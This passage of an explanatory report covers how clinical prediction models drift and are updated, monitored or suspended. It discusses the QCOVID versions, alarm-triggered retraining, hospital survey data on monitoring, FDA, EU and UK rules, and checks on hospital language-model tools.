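The procedure's weakness is that it relies on statistical significance. With enough patients, it will select a full refit even if the improvement is too small to change any doctor's decision, as an AUROC gain of 0.01 may well be. It can also miss a real need to update the model when there are few patients. For the fever model, it selected a refit when all the data were available but kept the original model in 65% of simulated small samples.

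The team that followed the veterans' kidney injury models for nine years later designed a similar test that also works for machine learning models. In simulations, its recommendations mostly suited the type of shift. It usually recommended no update or a modest recalibration when only the mix of patients changed, an intercept correction when the outcome became more or less common, and a refit when the predictors' relationship to the outcome changed. On real admissions to veterans' hospitals, it sometimes recommended a simpler update than later results justified because the samples were small. That is probably the better error, since a hospital can update again when it has more data.

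*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the closed testing procedure to data on lung transplant patients every three months, 24 times in all. The procedure selected no update 12 times, an intercept correction three times, a correction of intercept and slope four times and a refit five times. This required estimating 86 parameters in total. Refitting every quarter would have required 15 each time, or 360 in total.

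In *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline*, Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024) studied predictions of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis and concluded that no single method is best for every model. With such an outcome, even a small correction is partly out of date, because the patients whose outcomes are complete entered the data at least five years earlier.

### Updating on a schedule or after an alarm

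Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes updating models on a fixed schedule as inefficient and sometimes harmful, though many hospitals would find it easiest to update every model once a year. The alternative is to update a model when a monitor detects a change.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this on records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a neural network on data from general medical patients from 2010 to 2018. Every 24 hours, it used 91 pieces of information, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

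The monitor compared the network's outputs for recent patients with its outputs for earlier ones, so it did not have to wait for data on deaths. It found shifts when the patients were younger, came from nursing homes or went to a different type of hospital. It also found a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the network's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive heart test. It also found none when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but a 14-day window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

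Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version retrained at most once every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of data. The paper reports that during the pandemic this raised the AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model. That is hard to believe, because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, while the paper's other AUROCs for the network are mostly between 0.75 and 0.87. The team also compared many settings and reported the best, apparently choosing it on the same months used to measure the gain, which would inflate the result. The study is reasonable evidence that updating after an alarm helped, but not of how much.

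Like any alarm that doesn't use outcomes, this one would also miss the effect of a new treatment such as dexamethasone.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared update policies over a longer period, but for predicting default on consumer loans, using data on 1.35 million of them. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and followed it through nine years of new loans. Besides accuracy, they measured volatility, defined as the sum of the average yearly changes in AUROC and in calibration error.

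| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| Update only after a large enough shift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Yearly recalibration made the probabilities more accurate on average but less steady. Rahman and Tabassum used isotonic regression, which can fit almost any rising curve. They fitted it to one year's loans and applied it to the next year's, so it probably carried over some of the first year's chance patterns. The intercept and slope formula adjusts only two numbers, so its results should vary less.

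The selective policy used one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years, but its thresholds were set with hindsight, using data from those same years. The confidence intervals for volatility overlap, and the one for the model without updates excludes that model's own measured value. The finding about unsteady recalibration is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to set a hospital's update schedule. A hospital has far fewer outcomes than a lender with over a million loans, so its yearly corrections would be even noisier.

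### QCOVID, from the first wave to Omicron

England used QCOVID, which its Chief Medical Officer had commissioned, to decide who should stay at home. Clift, Coupland and colleagues (2020), in *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, presented it as a "living" model that they would keep updating. According to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*, the first version used 40 variables, such as age, ethnicity, deprivation and medical conditions, to predict the chance that a person would catch the virus and then die of it or be admitted to hospital within 90 days.

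Before QCOVID, the government chose people for its Shielded Patient List mostly by their medical conditions, which ignored how several moderate risks could add up. According to PoliticsHome, two million people were already on the list. In February 2021, the government added people whose risk, as estimated by QCOVID, was above a threshold. ITV News' *New shielding criteria* (2021) reports that 1.7 million people were added, 820,000 of whom moved up the queue for a vaccine. Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues (2023), in *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults*, put the number added at 1.5 million.

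According to NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment*, people qualified if their risk of catching and dying of COVID-19 was at least 0.5%, or at least ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. Where records were incomplete, the software deliberately assumed a higher risk, for example by using the highest-risk ethnicity when a person's ethnicity was missing. Some women were flagged because old records of diabetes in pregnancy looked like current diabetes, an error that recalibration would not have corrected. Doctors could take these women off the list.

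The 0.5% threshold was vulnerable because the model was trained on data from January to April 2020, and by February 2021 infection rates, treatment and the virus itself had all changed. Whether someone the model put above 0.5% really had that much risk depended on its calibration. NHS England told doctors that the model had performed in the "excellent range" on independent data, but this was judged by Harrell's C statistic, which measures ranking, as the AUROC does. The threshold of ten times the normal risk was less vulnerable, because if everybody's risk doubles, the ratio between two people's risks stays the same.

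Later versions followed the vaccines and the virus:

| Version | Whom it was built on | Period |
|---|---|---|
| QCOVID1 | 6.08 million adults | January–April 2020 |
| QCOVID2 | Unvaccinated people with a positive test | December 2020–June 2021 |
| QCOVID3 | 6.95 million people with one or two vaccine doses | December 2020–June 2021 |
| QCOVID4 | 1.30 million people with a positive test | December 2021–March 2022 |

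The third version had little data on who remained at risk after full vaccination, because few deaths had occurred in that group. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death and hospital admission in adults* reports 2,031 deaths among vaccinated people, but only 81 of them came at least 14 days after a second dose.

Hippisley-Cox and colleagues then tested three of the versions on 145,397 people who caught the virus during the Omicron wave, 461 of whom died. The C statistics below are for men:

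| Method | C statistic, deaths | C statistic, admissions | Deaths among the 3,600 people it rated at highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCOVID1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | – |
| QCOVID2 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 307 |
| QCOVID4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 333 |
| NHS Digital's list of conditions | – | – | 95 |

The older versions still ranked people by risk of death almost as well as the new one, but QCOVID2 greatly overestimated the risks. QCOVID1 can't be compared on this point because its predictions include the chance of catching the virus. *Severity of the Omicron SARS‐CoV‐2 variant compared with the previous lineages* cites a 67% lower risk of death with Omicron than with Delta, after adjustment for vaccination and many other factors. If that reduction was about the same for everyone, a simple intercept correction would have removed the part of the overestimate due to Omicron's lower severity.

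Vaccination was different, because it changed some people's risk much more than others'. In QCOVID4, men with at least four doses had a 92% lower risk of death than unvaccinated men who were otherwise similar. QCOVID2 would have given two such men the same score. Recalibration could not have separated them, so the number of doses had to be added as a predictor.

The comparison with NHS Digital's list is imperfect because doctors drew up that list to find people likely to benefit from particular drugs, rather than those most likely to die. QCOVID4 also had an easy test, since its validation patients came from other doctors' practices but the same months as its training patients. The test therefore can't show how well the model would have predicted deaths in the next wave.

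That mattered because the Omicron version did not appear until June 2023, a year after NHS Digital had closed the Shielded Patient List. *QCovid algorithm*, the official record of the tool from the Department for Health and Social Care and NHS Digital, lists no routine maintenance schedule and, as of April 2022, no further planned updates. It also warns that the absolute risks came from a period before newer variants, so doctors should use the tool mainly as a guide to relative risk. That was sensible advice for a model that ranked patients well but gave outdated probabilities. A quick intercept correction in early 2022 would have been more useful than a better model 18 months later.

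### How an update can make a model worse

A hospital that updates its model quickly may fit it to a wave that is already over. Suppose a wave doubles the death rate from 10% to 20% for two months. The hospital learns each outcome after 30 days and recalibrates at the end of the third month. The only complete outcomes from that quarter are for patients seen during the wave, so the hospital doubles the model's predictions after the death rate has returned to 10%. The model then predicts twice the true risk, having predicted half of it during the wave. The Munich surgery model recovered without retraining when planned operations resumed, which suggests that waiting can be the right choice.

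Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network adjusts its weights to new cases and gets worse at old ones. Subasri and colleagues saw this when they trained the Toronto network for too long on recent patients. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, describe a program for outlining blood vessels in eye scans that worked on healthy eyes but not on diseased ones. The team retrained it on diseased eyes, but had to ask how to keep it accurate on healthy ones and how many newly labelled scans they would need. They argue that medicine has no systematic science of retraining, partly because researchers expect more credit for a new model than for maintaining an old one.

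As a safeguard, a hospital should test every update on data from earlier patients as well as recent ones. It should also compare the new version with the old one on patients that neither was trained on, and keep the old version in case it has to switch back.

An update can also build the effects of the model's own advice into its new predictions, which led to deaths in the earlier case of the 100 flagged patients. Before lowering any predictions, a hospital should check whether deaths fell just as much among patients whose doctors never saw the predictions. If they did, something other than the model caused the fall, and recalibration is safe.

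Frequent updates also make a model harder to test. If it changes with every new patient, each version can be tested on only one patient, as Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. They propose validating the updating process as a whole, by recording each prediction before its outcome is known and tracking the errors over time. Frequent updates may also give a patient whose health is stable a different risk estimate each month, which is hard for a doctor to explain. The software is a burden too. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients in New York, notes that even the method for filling in missing values may need its own automatic updates.

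### How much should pandemic data count afterwards?

If developers give all past patients equal weight, the model lags behind any trend. Suppose a death rate falls steadily from 5% to 3% over five years. A model trained on all five years will predict about 4% on average, which matches the death rate midway through the period but is a third too high by the end.

One solution is to discount old data. If each month counts 5% less than the month after it, a patient from a year ago has a weight of 0.95¹², or 0.54, and the model relies on the equivalent of about 20 months of data. Jenkins and colleagues call this "forgetting" past data and say the right rate is an open question. One approach is to try several rates and keep the one that would have best predicted recent outcomes, but this takes a lot of computing.

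Discounting older data doesn't suit a pandemic, because that data may be more relevant. In April 2021, this rule would have given a surgical patient from April 2020 nearly twice the weight of one from April 2019, even though the 2019 patient was probably more typical once planned operations had resumed.

A better approach is to separate the level of risk from the weights. Jenkins and colleagues cite a method called temporal recalibration, which estimates the predictors' weights from all the data and the baseline risk from a recent period only. Developers can also add a term for the disrupted months:

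logit p = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c × wave

Here "wave" is 1 for patients from those months and 0 for everyone else. The number c accounts for the wave's unusual level of risk, so patients from the wave can still help estimate the effect of age without raising the predictions for ordinary months. This works only if the wave changed every patient's odds by a similar factor. If it also changed how strongly age or low oxygen was related to risk, the model needs separate weights for them during the wave, and few hospitals have enough patients from the wave to estimate those weights.

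Data from spring 2020 should have little influence on the baseline for a model of ordinary surgery or kidney injury. But the data are worth keeping, even if a developer leaves them out of training, because they provide the best available test of how a model behaves when hospitals suddenly fill with different patients.

### When to switch a model off

Using a model can be worse than treating nobody, even if the model still ranks patients well. For the disease whose prevalence fell from 20% to 5%, suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, which gives each needless treatment 0.25 times the weight of a needed one. The uncorrected model flags 300 of 1,000 patients, of whom 40 have the disease, so its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.260 × 0.25 = −0.025. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, so the hospital should switch the model off until it is corrected.

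After an intercept correction, the model flags only 60 patients, 20 of whom have the disease. Its net benefit is now 0.020 − 0.040 × 0.25 = 0.010, so it is worth using again. The hospital should refit, replace or stop using a model if its net benefit stays below that of a simpler rule even after recalibration. This happened with the COVID-19 models in London that did no better than age or oxygen level.

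It helps to set a limit on a model's error in advance, because staff under pressure may otherwise argue about whether the errors are bad enough to act on. In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) suggests temporarily suspending a model's recommendations when its calibration error passes a fixed limit. In a simulated year of use, the calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12, passing the limit by the sixth month, while the AUROC stayed around 0.83. The simulation only illustrates the idea and gives no reason for choosing one limit over another. A hospital would do better to base the limit on net benefit, since a calibration error that is harmless far from the decision threshold can be dangerous close to it.

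A hospital can hide a model's predictions from doctors while the software keeps running. Every patient then becomes part of a hold-out set, which gives the hospital the cleanest possible data for recalibration. Hiding the predictions is also quick and easy to reverse, while a refit may take months of data from new patients. But doctors who rely on the model need something to use in the meantime, even if it is only the rule they followed before.

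## Who has to watch deployed models, and do they?

In the United States, checking deployed models falls mostly to hospitals and is largely voluntary. Of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 58% said they had evaluated or monitored most or all of those models after launch. Suppliers have legal duties if their software counts as a medical device, but much hospital software does not. Language models are the hardest to monitor because they often give no probability that a hospital could compare with outcomes.

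### What hospitals say they check

The main source of figures is the American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. According to a University of Minnesota summary, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias, meaning errors that are more common in some patient groups than in others.

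Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give the results for 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive models:

| What the hospital checked on its own data | Most or all models | At least a few models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 79% | 18% |

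If the columns are shares of the same total, only about 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring at all. Far more didn't know, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems. (A 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, gives 58% as the share of hospitals that monitor at all, which is too low.)

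The survey probably makes monitoring look better than it is, because a single check after launch counts as a yes, hospitals assessed themselves, and about half of those surveyed didn't reply. The questionnaire also gives sensitivity and specificity as its examples of accuracy. A hospital could measure both every year, truthfully answer yes, and still miss a loss of calibration, which is the more common way for a model to decline.

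Some hospitals are much less likely to check than others:

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Checked accuracy of most or all | Monitored most or all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 38% |
| Large (about 400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 65% |
| Small (under about 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 53% |
| Uses the leading record software | 90% | 80% | 63% |
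| Uses other record software | 50% | 52% | 49% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in the 2023 data, local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models, which suggests that money and expertise matter. A small hospital that buys a model has fewer staff to test it and fewer patients to test it on.

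But the gap extends beyond poor hospitals. Out of every 100 independent hospitals, 37 use predictive models, and about 23 of those 37 don't monitor most of their models. Out of every 100 hospitals in larger systems, 86 use predictive models, and about 33 of those 86 don't monitor most of theirs. Since about 70% of American hospitals belong to systems, roughly three quarters of the hospitals that don't monitor most of their models are in systems.

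It is also often unclear who is responsible for checking models. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers can catch more mistakes, but each may assume that another is doing the checking.

Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has said he doesn't believe any American health system can validate an algorithm that is in clinical use. Angus, Khera and colleagues quote him in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, their October 2025 report of a meeting held by the journal *JAMA*. His claim is not literally true, because Michigan researchers validated the Epic sepsis model on their own hospital's patients, but that was a research project on one model. Hospitals that use predictive AI now report about five uses for it on average,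 and few could repeat such a project for each one every year.

### Which models the FDA regulates

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. It has cleared more than 1,200 AI devices, most of them for medical imaging. Angus and colleagues point out that clearance doesn't always require evidence that patients do better. A 2016 law excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on which software the definition still covers.

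To be exempt, software has to meet four criteria. Among other things, it can't analyse medical images, it has to support the clinician's decision without dictating it, and it has to explain the basis of its advice well enough that the clinician need not rely on it. The January 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software may now offer a single recommendation, where before it had to offer several, and the FDA no longer strictly rules out risk scores. In some cases the FDA relies on "enforcement discretion", which means the software may still be a device but the agency doesn't intend to apply the rules to it.

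Law firms and consultancies have picked out these examples from the guidance:

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Needs review before sale |
| Estimates longer-term risk of death and complications after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis, for a clinician to finalise | Enforcement discretion |
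| Writes discharge papers | Not a device |

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't say how far ahead software must predict to avoid review. A score like 4C, which predicts death at any time during a hospital stay, falls somewhere between the first two examples. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also deleted most of the wording that automatically made time-critical software a device but kept it in at least one place, possibly by oversight.

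It makes sense to regulate urgent predictions more strictly, because a doctor has little time to question them. But this means the exemption is more likely to cover long-range predictions, whose outcomes take the longest to appear, and no FDA rule requires the supplier of an exempt model to check whether its predictions were right.

### Updating a regulated device

A manufacturer may need new permission from the FDA to change a regulated model, which discourages it from fixing drift. Predetermined change control plans are meant to solve this. *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes how a manufacturer lists certain changes in advance and explains how it will develop, test and introduce them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

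For a mortality model, for example, a plan might allow a yearly correction of the intercept, provided that calibration improves on the latest patients and doesn't worsen for any large group. Such a plan would have covered much of what happened to mortality models in 2020 and 2021, because the supplier can correct the average risk without knowing in advance why it will change. It would not have covered adding vaccine doses as a predictor, which nobody writing a plan in 2019 could have described, so the supplier would probably have had to apply again.

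The FDA has not settled how suppliers should watch for drift. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency noted that suppliers test many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave when conditions change. It asked suppliers and hospitals which measures they use, what prompts a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

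### Europe and Britain

European law puts more of the burden on suppliers. The EU's medical device rules require manufacturers to collect and review data on a device for as long as it is in use, and to report serious incidents. For high-risk AI, the EU's AI Act also requires suppliers to run a monitoring system after sale, and hospitals to monitor how the software works in practice and tell the supplier about problems. This would give European hospitals a legal duty that American hospitals mostly lack.

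A 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, so it should apply to medical devices. Until then, EU hospitals depend mainly on the older device rules, which make monitoring the manufacturer's duty.

Great Britain has its own device rules, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. Since June 2025, they have required manufacturers to actively track how their devices perform in use. As in the EU, these duties don't apply to software that doesn't count as a device.

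### Voluntary standards for American hospitals

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits American hospitals, tried to fill part of the gap by publishing guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance, which the Joint Commission calls "initial" and "high-level", doesn't tell hospitals how many patients to check or how large an error to tolerate. According to a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, it does advise them to ask suppliers how they tested a tool, how they looked for bias and whether they will refine the tool after installation.

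In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certificate that covers monitoring along with governance, data management, bias and staff training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certificate applies to organisations, not individual products. So a certified hospital can still be using a model that has drifted. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, the first health network to earn the certificate, announced its certification in July 2026.

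Voluntary standards can still have legal consequences. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *AI Governance in Health Care*, suggests that the certificate may serve as evidence in lawsuits, and that hospitals without a comparable system may face more scrutiny. But large hospitals that already monitor their models are probably the most likely to apply.

Angus and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the standards proposed so far check safety and whether the hospital followed a process, but not whether patients do better. A hospital could meet all of these standards with a well-calibrated model that doesn't change any patient's treatment.

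### Only the supplier can fix it, only the hospital can see it

A hospital that buys a model usually can't change its weights, and the supplier usually can't see what happened to the patients. This is a common arrangement, since 80% of the hospitals that used predictive models in 2024 had at least one from the company that makes their record software. Each side can do its part only if the other supplies something:

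| Task | Who is best placed | What they need from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a broken data feed | Hospital | A list of the inputs the model expects |
| Compare predictions with outcomes | Hospital | Access to every past prediction and the version that made it |
| Correct the weights | Supplier | Outcomes from enough patients |
| Test an update on local patients | Hospital | Advance notice, and both versions to compare |
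| Stop the alerts | Hospital | A way to switch them off without the supplier's help |

A hospital can draw the wrong conclusion about a model's errors if it doesn't know which version made each prediction. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths in each half of the year, and the supplier replaces it with a new version in July without telling the hospital. In the first half 100 patients die, and in the second half 50 do. The O:E ratio for the whole year is 150/200 = 0.75. If the hospital asks for all predictions to be cut by a quarter, the new version will still predict 75 deaths where 50 occur. The right response is to halve the new version's predictions or go back to the old version.

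Hospitals should settle these matters before the purchase, when they can still decline to buy. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, recommends that purchasing decisions cover software versions, update policies and who is responsible after something goes wrong. It also recommends that hospitals treat every update as a formal event, with tests chosen in advance and the ability to return to the earlier version. Small hospitals have little bargaining power, so they may have to accept the supplier's terms.

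A better model also has no effect until the hospital installs it, and some organisations kept Epic's original sepsis model long after its successor came out. If an outdated prediction harms a patient, it is uncertain whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is liable. Angus and colleagues find little case law on the question, so none of the three has a strong legal reason to take charge.

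### Monitoring language models

Hospitals have adopted language models faster than anyone has worked out how to monitor them. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive models. The most common use of generative AI, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Hospitals also used it for messages to patients (42%) and discharge summaries (34%).

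Part of the apparent growth comes from a change in what the survey counted. The 2024 figure of 32% included only tools built into the hospital's record system. The equivalent figure for 2025 is 61%, which is still nearly double. Many of these uses are small, though. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems used generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% used it throughout.

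The hospitals that adopted it first were not the ones that checked their predictive models most thoroughly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) hospitals carried out on most or all of their predictive models in 2024:

| Checks on predictive models | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year |
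|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Careful hospitals may have waited to use generative AI until they had safeguards. Ownership could also explain part of the pattern in these raw figures. For-profit hospitals report unusually thorough checks, and only 7% were already using generative AI, while 51% planned to.

Nobody has published national figures on how many hospitals monitor their language models. The hospital association added a question about this to its questionnaire in 2025 (AHA, 2025), but Richwine and colleagues don't report the answers. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence from systems that monitor clinical AI of any kind in routine care. According to Angus and colleagues, studies of note-drafting software mostly measure whether doctors and patients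 like it and how it affects doctors' work.

The usual monitoring methods don't transfer easily to models that write text. A sepsis model gives each patient a predicted probability, so the hospital can later count how many patients had sepsis and calculate the ratio of observed to expected cases (the O:E ratio). A discharge summary has no predicted probability, so there is no O:E ratio to calculate. The patient's later outcomes also don't reveal whether the summary left out an allergy, so somebody has to check it against the record.

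This takes a lot of reading. Suppose 2% of draft summaries contain a serious error, and an update raises this to 4%. By the formula used earlier for event rates, a hospital needs to check about 480 summaries to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase. At ten minutes each, that is 80 hours of a clinician's time for one update to one tool. A hospital that checks only 100 summaries and finds no serious errors still can't rule out a true rate of nearly 3%.

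It takes less work to keep a fixed set of test cases and run every new version of the model on them before it reaches patients. Clinicians mark the important facts in each case once, and afterwards they mostly need to read the summaries that changed. The hospital doesn't have to wait for patient outcomes, and it needs fewer cases to compare two versions on the same cases than on different patients. It can do this only if the supplier announces updates and lets it try the new version first.

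A fixed set also goes out of date. One assembled in 2019 would have contained no COVID-19 patients, so it could not have shown how a model handled them. The set also has to cover each task separately, because performance on one may not predict performance on another. The review that misread the hospital survey also mentions a voice-based patient-monitoring system that completed 94% of its questions about daily activities but under 10% of those about treatments.

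Hospitals could also track how much doctors change the drafts. A sudden rise in corrections after an update is a good reason to investigate. Fewer corrections could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them closely. Hospitals could find out which by having a second clinician check a random sample of the drafts that doctors approved unchanged.

Most of these tools are not regulated as medical devices in the United States. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, thinks it is still unclear how the FDA will treat products with many uses. Angus and colleagues explain that this is hard because the FDA reviews a device for its intended use, and a general language model may have hundreds of uses.

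Language models could also disrupt the predictive models that hospitals use. In 2025, 45% of hospitals used generative AI to suggest or generate billing codes from patients' records. If the software records more diagnoses than staff did, patients will look sicker in their records, and a model that counts long-term illnesses will produce higher predictions. A model that uses codes to define its outcome, as the German sepsis and delirium models did, could suddenly look miscalibrated. Hospitals can anticipate this dataset shift because they know when they will switch the software on.

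### Should each hospital do its own monitoring?

Monitoring is expensive, and almost nobody pays hospitals for it. Angus and colleagues warn that evaluating a tool's effect on patients can cost more than developing the tool. They doubt that even large, well-resourced health systems could do these evaluations routinely and quickly.

Hospitals can solve the problem of small numbers by monitoring models together. As shown earlier, it takes about 315 patients to detect a rise in an event rate from 10% to 15%. A small hospital that uses a model on five patients a week would need 63 weeks to reach that number, while forty such hospitals pooling their data would need less than two. Pooling is by far the quickest way to find a cause that the hospitals have in common, such as a new treatment, a new variant or a supplier's update.

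Pooling is a poor way to detect a fault at a single hospital. If the event rate doubles from 10% to 20% at one of the forty hospitals, the pooled rate rises only to 10.25%, which is too small a rise for any monitor to detect. The central body would also have to analyse each hospital separately, which brings back the problem of small numbers. However, many local faults come from the data feed, and the hospital can find those by checking its own inputs.

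A sensible division of the work would therefore leave the hospital with data checks and the power to switch a model off, and have a shared body compare predictions with outcomes. The supplier could do this because it already has many customers using the same model, but an independent body would be more credible because the supplier has a commercial interest in the result. Epic and the Michigan researchers have already disagreed about how well Epic's sepsis model worked.

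Sentinel, an FDA-supported system, uses health data from many organisations to watch for problems with medical products. Angus and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which hospitals would keep their own records and share only the analysis. They caution that Sentinel took considerable effort to build, and that monitoring AI would need more detailed data, including how staff used each tool. Randomised comparisons would also need agreement on the ethics, because some institutions treat them as routine quality improvement and others as research that an ethics board has to approve.

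Money could speed this up. Angus and colleagues point to the federal programme that spent $35 billion on electronic records, after which more than 97% of health care systems adopted them within a decade. That suggests subsidies can work, but hospitals use a record system every day and benefit from a monitor only when something goes wrong. They would be more likely to keep a monitor running if payment or accreditation depended on it.
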